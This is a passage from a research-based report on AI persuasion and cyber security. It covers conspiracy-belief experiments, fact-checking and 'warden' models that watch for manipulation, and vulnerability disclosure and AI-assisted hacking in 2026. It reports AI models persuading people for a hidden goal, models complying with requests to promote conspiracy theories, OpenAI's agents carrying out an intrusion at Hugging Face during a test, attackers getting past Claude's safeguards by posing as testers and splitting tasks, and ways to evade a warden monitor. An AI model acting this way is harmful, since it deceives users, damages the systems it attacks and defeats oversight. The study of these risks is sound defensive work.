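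In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an unrelated chat. A single message written for each person had about 79% of the conversation's effect, which matters for defense because a message is much easier to deliver than a conversation. The treatment also worked on people who distrusted AI, though somewhat less well.

These effects are large for such a brief treatment, but only 23% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured belief only immediately after the conversation this time, so evidence that the change lasts still comes mainly from the 2024 study. Their participants had also agreed to discuss their beliefs for money, whereas a campaign would have to reach people who may not want to be corrected.

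### Whether truth has an advantage

If facts are what persuade people, true beliefs might be easier to spread than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Another AI rated 91% of the theories false.

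The first AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued in favor. This was partly because in about 15% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers find this hard to counter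 because no single sentence is false.

Some developers build such a limit into the model. When the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16–23 points. A propagandist could choose one of those three, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The fall in belief with GPT-5.2 came from one company's restraint, which would protect the public only if other developers did the same.

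Truth had some advantages that didn't depend on the developer. An AI arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for an AI arguing in favor. The share of people willing to post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points after an AI argued for it. These were mock posts, but if people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, falsehoods may spread less than private belief would suggest.

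Corrections also worked. After a second conversation in which the AI rebutted its earlier false claims, belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level. But participants received the correction immediately, along with an admission that the AI had deceived them, and victims of real propaganda rarely get either.

Outside conspiracy theories, one experiment found that truth had no overall persuasive advantage when people got no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without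 that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

True claims are not reliably more persuasive than false ones within a single conversation. Truth gains an advantage when people soon find out who was right, when a correction reaches the people who heard the falsehood, or when the AI won't lie. People get quick feedback on a recipe or a computer program, but seldom on a foreign war or the long-term effects of a medicine.

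### Community Notes and AI fact-checkers

The best-studied system in real use for correcting falsehoods is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Neither the company nor any one political side controls the corrections, but reaching agreement takes time.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, cites a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which notes took an average of 24 hours to appear. Individual users were much faster, disputing 99.3% of the misleading posts in replies within two hours. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut a post's subsequent reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the reposting had already happened. This is another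 deployment gap, of hours instead of months, and faster notes would narrow it.

Notes may also do little to change the behavior of the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that accounts went on posting much as before after their first correction, although their posts drew fewer replies, mainly in the first week.

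AI could write corrections within seconds, and users of X already ask its chatbot, Grok, whether posts are true. But speed helps only if the answers improve people's judgment. In a 2024 experiment, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on each. ChatGPT recognized most of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines it had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false ones it had labeled unsure. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may also check their answers less.

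### Detectors, labels and warnings

People can't reliably recognize fakes by looking or listening. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people judged correctly about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Software can do better, but often only on the kinds of fakes its developers trained it on. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that were circulating online in 2024 and found that leading open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower on them than on older tests.

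Provenance standards instead record where a file came from. Under the best-known standard, C2PA, a camera or AI program attaches a digitally signed record that shows if anyone has altered the file. Forgers can remove the record, so a missing one proves little until most honest files carry them. The records also help only if platforms show them to users. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers, in a description they had to open.

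Even correct AI labels may not help people tell true content from false. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Knowing that AI wrote something doesn't tell readers whether it is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

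Warning people that an AI may be trying to influence them looks more promising. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, not yet peer reviewed, this warning cut the AI's effect on political opinions by about 48%, from about 8.4 points to roughly 4.4. Also telling participants which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.

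The warning did not measurably reduce general trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it also makes accurate arguments less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect on conspiracy beliefs only from 10.9 points to 9.1. That could mean warnings weaken one-sided arguments more than well-supported ones, which is what a defender would want. However, the wording and subjects differed between the studies, and given the margin of error in *Just the Facts*, the warning could have cut the AI's effect by half.

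### A personal AI on the user's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes protecting people from highly persuasive AI by giving each person an assistant that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone and can check links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He doesn't expect people to outargue a superintelligent persuader alone, but he hopes they can resist it with the help of a "slightly less" capable assistant.

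*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this contest. In the experiment, 120 people made decisions with an AI's help, such as which job candidate to hire, which fund to invest in or which files a coding program could open. In half the conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fees. Some participants also had a "warden", an AI that read the conversation and sent them private advice. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the manipulator, Gemini 3 Flash.

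The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced the manipulator's success most with investments, by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, by 19 points. The hiring reduction could have been due to chance. The warden may have helped less there because steering someone toward a candidate looks much like ordinary discussion.

Wachowiak and colleagues then simulated the same kind of contest with AI models also playing the users. Without a warden, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations. A warden as strong as the manipulator cut this to 10.8%, and one no stronger than the user it protected cut it to 13.5%. This supports Buterin's hope that a weaker assistant can help against a stronger persuader, at least when the models are about a generation apart.

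Wardens also gave bad advice about honest AIs. In the experiment with people, they made users 8.6 percentage points less likely to accept a good recommendation. Some of those users found sensible compromises, such as sharing one file instead of a whole folder, but the cost matters because most conversations are honest. If a missed good recommendation were as costly as a successful manipulation, a warden would be worth having only when the share of manipulative conversations exceeded:

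8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

If a successful manipulation did 100 times as much harm, as a scam might, the threshold would fall to about 0.25%, or 1 conversation in 400. A warden therefore makes more sense for bank transfers than for everyday questions.

Another experiment suggests that simple designs may work best. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that looks for manipulation in live conversations on 150 people. Without the tool, participants followed manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. Briefing people in advance, or making them write a response to each warning, produced no significant reduction. Most people still failed to spot manipulation themselves, and 80% never flagged an instance.

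People who don't notice manipulation have little reason to install a tool against it. In the same experiment, those who trusted AI more also followed its manipulative advice more often, so the people who most need protection may be the least likely to look for it. Buterin gives no figures on how many people use Message Checker. He concedes that universal adoption would be very difficult, and suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers might be enough if the important decisions come quickly. That might keep a government from acting on bad advice, but would leave voters and pensioners unprotected. Phone makers could reach everyone by building the assistant into their phones, but they would then control it.

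Who controls an AI assistant matters because an assistant that people trust can be very good at persuading them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got no feedback kept following an AI that was always wrong, so the owner of a disloyal assistant could mislead its users for a long time. Running the assistant on the user's own device stops a company from secretly changing it, but most people couldn't tell whether it was loyal when they installed it. They would have to rely on outside experts to test it, and on having several assistants to choose from.

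The warden, the assistant that advises the target, may not have to be one of the most capable models. In the simulations, the two wardens that best balanced protection against false alarms were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. People could therefore still run a useful warden at home under a rule against publishing the parameters of leading models. But the manipulators in these tests never saw the warden's advice. A real attacker would know that many targets had a warden, and could download the same model and revise messages until they got past it.

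## Cyber in the field: finding flaws and getting them fixed

The tests on simulated networks left out the people who check a reported flaw, repair it and install the repair. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, show how much depends on these people. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that the start-up Calif found the flaws in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, and that the security company Wiz found them independently days later. One researcher with AI did in a week analysis that would once have taken a specialist team months, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. But PHP's developers didn't release repairs until October 21, four days after a cloud company spotted someone trying to exploit the flaws.

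After a flaw is found, someone has to verify that it is real and report it privately to the people who maintain the program. They then have to write and release a fix, and every organization that runs the program has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but people still set the pace of most of the later work.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

The best public record of those later stages comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to defenders. In its first update, on May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude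 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Repairs there came much more slowly. By May 22, maintainers had repaired 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic acknowledged in the update that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer on finding them. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

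The backlog has grown since then. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November. They cover open-source flaws of every severity:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
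| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic made more than six new reports for every additional patch. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports by November, so unanswered reports are not the main problem.

Some of the reports were recent, but that explains only part of the gap. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and by November that period had passed for everything it had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes released without an announcement. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company later removed many duplicate reports from its totals, so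 the figure of 1,596 was probably too high.

In the formal model of software flaws, better tools on both sides always help the attacker when the repair rate is below half. But the model treats all flaws as equally dangerous, and maintainers may be repairing the worst ones first.

Possible flaws also wait in a queue before they reach a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966. Anthropic says this human review limits the whole process, and it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

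### Doubts about the counts

The firms judged 94% of the flaws they checked to be real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the faulty code. Mythos Preview had a much lower yield on the file-transfer tool curl. It reported five flaws, and curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

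Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, recounts Stenberg's experience in a September audit of Anthropic's records, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same set. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. If Claude exaggerates severity, a low repair rate would be less alarming, since maintainers can reasonably put off minor repairs. But they would also have to sort the dangerous flaws from the rest themselves.

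The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic's secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the description.

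### Who writes the repairs

Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says companies are faster largely because they can change their own programs immediately, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source program has to go through its maintainers.

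OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing is Daybreak, which gives defenders access to the company's cyber models. One part of it, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), launched in June and tries to reduce maintainers' workload directly. Security engineers check what the AI finds before a maintainer sees it, then help with the repair. In the first week, the initiative found hundreds of bugs, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits. Its engineers sent maintainers 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports across 19 projects. A proposed change saves a maintainer more work than a report does, but Trail of Bits had to clear the schedules of dozens of engineers to do this work.

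Skilled people are therefore still the scarce resource. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl and the programming language Python, while Anthropic's reports had reached 680 projects by November. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for defenders such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. That will help organizations with engineers who can act on what a model finds, but a town with one IT technician may learn of more problems than it can fix.

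Maintainers also receive false reports. A careless user can generate a plausible report in minutes, and an expert has to spend time disproving it. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that in January Stenberg stopped paying rewards for curl bugs because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Better models may produce fewer false reports, but they will also find more real flaws for maintainers to fix.

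### Getting repairs installed

The Costa Rica News reports that in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time organizations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. Administrators also have more patches to install. Clubic reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, then more than 1,000 in both October and November, with the higher total in October. If AI helps software companies release patches faster than administrators can test them, some of the delay moves from those companies to their customers.

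In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped setting fixed deadlines for repairs. It now tells organizations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines reachable from the internet, in some cases within three days. This is sensible triage, but it means organizations will leave many known flaws open for longer.

Some equipment will never get a patch. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration, although its manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March. One of the decoy machines VulnCheck runs to catch attackers recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database. Owners can only replace the controller or keep it off the internet. When saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets, French investigators found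 controllers of the same family among the compromised equipment. France blames the sabotage on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but VulnCheck attributes the attempts on its decoys to unrelated opportunists.

### Attacks that used AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appeared to have broken into telecommunications companies and government databases. The hackers ran the operation, and Claude mostly advised them and wrote code.

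AI acted with much more autonomy in an operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers who the company believes were sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to be a security firm testing its clients and by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign, but it published too few technical details for outsiders to check the 80–90% figure. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

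Amazon's security team described a less sophisticated campaign that had far more victims. In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker or small group, apparently after money and with limited skills, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls what traffic may enter a network, so whoever controls it is well placed to attack everything behind it. The attackers looked for firewalls with login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords on those that required only a password, without exploiting any software flaw. When they met a well-protected network, they generally gave up and looked for an easier one.

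Criminals have also used AI to find new flaws. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google had found the first confirmed case of a criminal group using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably prevented that. The tool's developer released a patch after Google reported the flaw.

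By autumn, attackers were using ready-made systems in which several AI agents share the work of an intrusion. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes one attacker who used such a system to scan organizations across Asia for weaknesses from late August to early October, and another system found in activity against American aerospace companies. Scanning is only preparation, so the Asian case is little evidence of how often such systems get in. Google also found that criminals steal other people's access to AI models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. These thieves pay almost nothing for computing, which makes the attacker's side of the cost ratio even lower than test results imply.

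The exploit_agent system, which turned new patches into attacks without human help, had already stolen data from real victims when Google's analysts found its server. Its operator still chose the targets, and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. In all these campaigns a person chose to attack, unlike in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

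In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*, Markovic (2026) quotes Google's judgment that the methods of intrusion haven't changed. Attackers still use stolen passwords and exploit unpatched systems, but they can do so faster and against more targets. The AI systems also leave traces that make them easier to detect, which agrees with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evading detection. Google expects AI systems to become stealthier.

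### Whether attackers are exploiting more flaws

The evidence of an AI-driven surge in exploitation was weak for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reported that attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication, close to his figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. He judged that AI-assisted discovery had had a real but modest effect.

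Later figures look worse. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the eight months to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks on zero-days rose only from an average of 8 a month to 11, so most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. Zero-day attacks jumped to 22 in August, but one month's count is too small to establish a trend.

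VulnCheck's list has also grown much faster since the summer. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to it in 2025, and Clubic gives a total of 1,363 for 2026 by the middle of November:

| Period | Flaws added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| January–June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 868 | about 190 |

So the claim that there was no clear rise was reasonable in July but not in November. VulnCheck adds a flaw when it learns of an attack, so better monitoring could account for some of the increase. The figures don't show that AI caused the rest.

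Attackers still exploit only a small share of published flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count and 0.23% by Google's, which covers a narrower set of attacks. That share has stayed low because the number of published flaws has grown quickly, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. But a steady share of a much larger number of flaws means more attacks, and a hospital cares about how many flaws criminals are using against it.

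Old flaws remain useful to attackers too. Slightly more than half of the flaws VulnCheck added in 2025 had identifiers from earlier years. Repairing every new flaw immediately would therefore not be enough for an organization with a backlog of old ones.

Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That is still longer than the 43 days organizations typically take to install a patch, but many attacks come much sooner. In the first half of 2026, 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

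Publishing a flaw that defenders have found can also help attackers. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that staff use to control computers remotely. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within a week. An organization that took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed to all six.

### Organizations that update slowly

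Averages combine very different companies. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organizations, such as large technology companies, from what they call trailing-edge ones, which rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login.

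Their argument is that many of these firms have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a hacker's time. Skilled attackers were scarce, and they had richer victims to choose from. A firm that rarely suffered an attack could sensibly decide to spend little on security. An attacker's calculation is roughly:

expected profit = chance of success × value of the loot − cost of the attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hacker has a 5% chance of getting $20,000 out of a small company, and that the attempt takes $3,000 worth of his time. He expects to lose $2,000, so he leaves the company alone. If AI cuts the cost of the attempt to $300, he expects to make $700, even though the company's defenses are no worse. To make the attack unprofitable again, the company would have to push his chance of success below 1.5%.

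The firewall campaign fits this argument well, since an attacker of limited skill profited from hundreds of organizations that hadn't taken basic precautions. It also shows that these precautions still work, because he avoided the networks that had them. If AI keeps getting cheaper and more capable, attackers may no longer have reason to give up on difficult targets. Murphy and Stone therefore think slow organizations will need to repair flaws faster than today's best defenders do now.

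They expect many firms to invest in security only after an attack has hurt them, as companies have done so far. A firm also bears only part of the damage, since customers whose data is stolen seldom get compensation. Such firms get some repairs without any effort when they use phones or online services that a large company keeps up to date. But many also run programs written specially for them, which nobody else will repair.

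### What would move the balance

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments from the scholarly literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer and called his assessments preliminary.

One traditional advantage of defenders on his list is that attacks take time, which gives a security team a chance to notice them. AI that completes an intrusion in an hour weakens that advantage unless detection speeds up as much. Another is that defenders design the systems attackers must break into. AI could strengthen this advantage by helping programmers rewrite old code so that whole classes of flaw disappear, which would improve security more than patching the flaws one at a time.

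Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy among the attackers' advantages. A model that finds more flaws helps with neither, but one that could thoroughly test a patch on a copy of a hospital's own systems would shorten the wait before the hospital installs it.

Lohn also considers different levels of AI ability and different degrees of control over who has it. Control matters because a backlog of unrepaired flaws becomes more dangerous once attackers have a model as good as the defenders'.

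Caleb Withers, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI had so far mostly strengthened defense. Earlier systems were good at recognizing malicious files and unusual activity, which is a defender's job. He warned that models able to write code and carry out long tasks on their own could shift the advantage to attackers. Events in 2026 partly support the warning. Attackers now have such models, but companies like Mozilla have also used them to repair their own software faster than was possible a year earlier.

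## How much time restricted release and pauses buy

Organizations that need months to repair their software may still be safe if attackers have to wait even longer for equally good AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, calls that wait the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants societies to use it to prepare. She thinks trying to contain a dangerous capability indefinitely would fail and would greatly restrict people's freedom.

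### Why the wait is temporary

Governments can keep track of the few developers at the frontier. But training costs fall, so a rule about models with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch ordinary landowners, because soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that governments could enforce controls on real nuclear weapons, at great cost, because those weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no ingredient that stays scarce in the same way.

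For Toner, the buffer begins when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it:

time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + lag until it is widely available

With two months' warning and a lag of six months, defenders have eight months. Toner would lengthen the lag by having developers delay open versions of new capabilities, and would lengthen the warning through better forecasts and tests. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, so she thought the buffer for that ability had already begun. The mid-2025 laboratory trial later found little measurable help for beginners, so that buffer may have lasted longer than she expected.

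*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could use the time gained from restricted release or a pause. Societal adaptation means anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write tailored emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords, the company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defense). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less (remedy).

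They present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, much as sea walls complement cuts in carbon emissions. Toner agrees that short delays are worthwhile. But if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive at once, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances".

### How far open models trail

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, so the lag that matters most is between the best closed models and the best open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this lag for hacking. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It then looked for the earliest closed model that had done equally well.

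Others have made similar estimates. The Decoder reports one by Lyptus Research, based on a separate set of hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, which has also measured general ability.

| Estimate | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
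| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Barry, cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

In 2025 AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on its hacking tests, so the lag had shortened by July. October's figure of 6–7 months comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the lag lengthened again. AISI also cautions against using its result to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

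How far Chinese models lag depends on the task. The Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against Mythos 5's 78.0%. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, nobody had independently verified these figures. But The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found a similar gap with Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, which trailed the best American models by a wide margin at building exploits.

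This gap helps defenders, who need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them, but it may not hold for whole intrusions. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a *WIRED* article, describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the goals, and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed 81%. Each attempt cost $2–3 with the DeepSeek model and $17–46 with the OpenAI model.

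Low prices let an attacker try more often. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But more attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this network than a closed model released seven months earlier.

### How long the defenses take

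Compare the lag with the time a repair takes. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, and the median organization in Verizon's study took 43 days to install patches:

90 + 43 = 133 days, or about 4.4 months

If somebody finds a flaw on the day a new closed model appears, that timetable just fits within a six-month lag and slightly overruns a four-month one. Many repairs take much longer, as Anthropic's backlog shows, so a few extra months will mostly help organizations that already fix flaws quickly.

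For some flaws, the buffer ends as soon as a developer publishes the fix. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its fixes can appear in the source code before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting a stronger model would not have prevented this. Mozilla could close the gap by shipping fixes sooner or keeping them private until release.

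Defenses against disease take much longer to put in place. Stockpiling respirators would take more than a year, cleaning the air in a country's buildings would take longer, and scientists can't start on a vaccine until they have the pathogen. AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other abilities, but if the lag in biology is also under a year, delaying open models by a few months would not give governments time to refit buildings. They would need much longer restraint or an earlier start.

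### Restricted release in practice

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered $100 million in free use, according to *Claude Mythos #2*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. In September, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of its Daybreak program.

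A company acting alone can control only its own model. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 was the next model to finish The Last Ones. It was weaker at building exploits and had safeguards, but Anthropic's chosen partners were the only ones with comparable help for just a short time. A leak could also end such a period. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

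Restricted access seems to have helped the chosen firms. Mediafax quotes a summary of a study in which 13 companies with Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, using Chinese technology firms as the comparison. The gain fell to about 40% when the comparison was with large firms elsewhere. Anthropic chose the companies, and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean that users have installed the fix.

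The US government imposed a restriction of its own, which bound one company for a matter of weeks. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both. By July the government had lifted the controls because Anthropic had added safeguards, according to SC Media, and CISA then began using Mythos to scan government systems.

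Z.ai tried a much weaker form of restraint in August, when it held back GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks to finish safety work. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, but people who have the parameters can often strip out a model's safeguards. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

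### The dispute over gating

In June, Jaya Baloo, the security chief of Aisle, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, set out both sides of the debate over restricting access, or gating, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* The case for gating is that many people currently lack the skill to attack. Elite state hackers will manage anyway, but restrictions make attacks harder for everyone else and slow the spread of new techniques.

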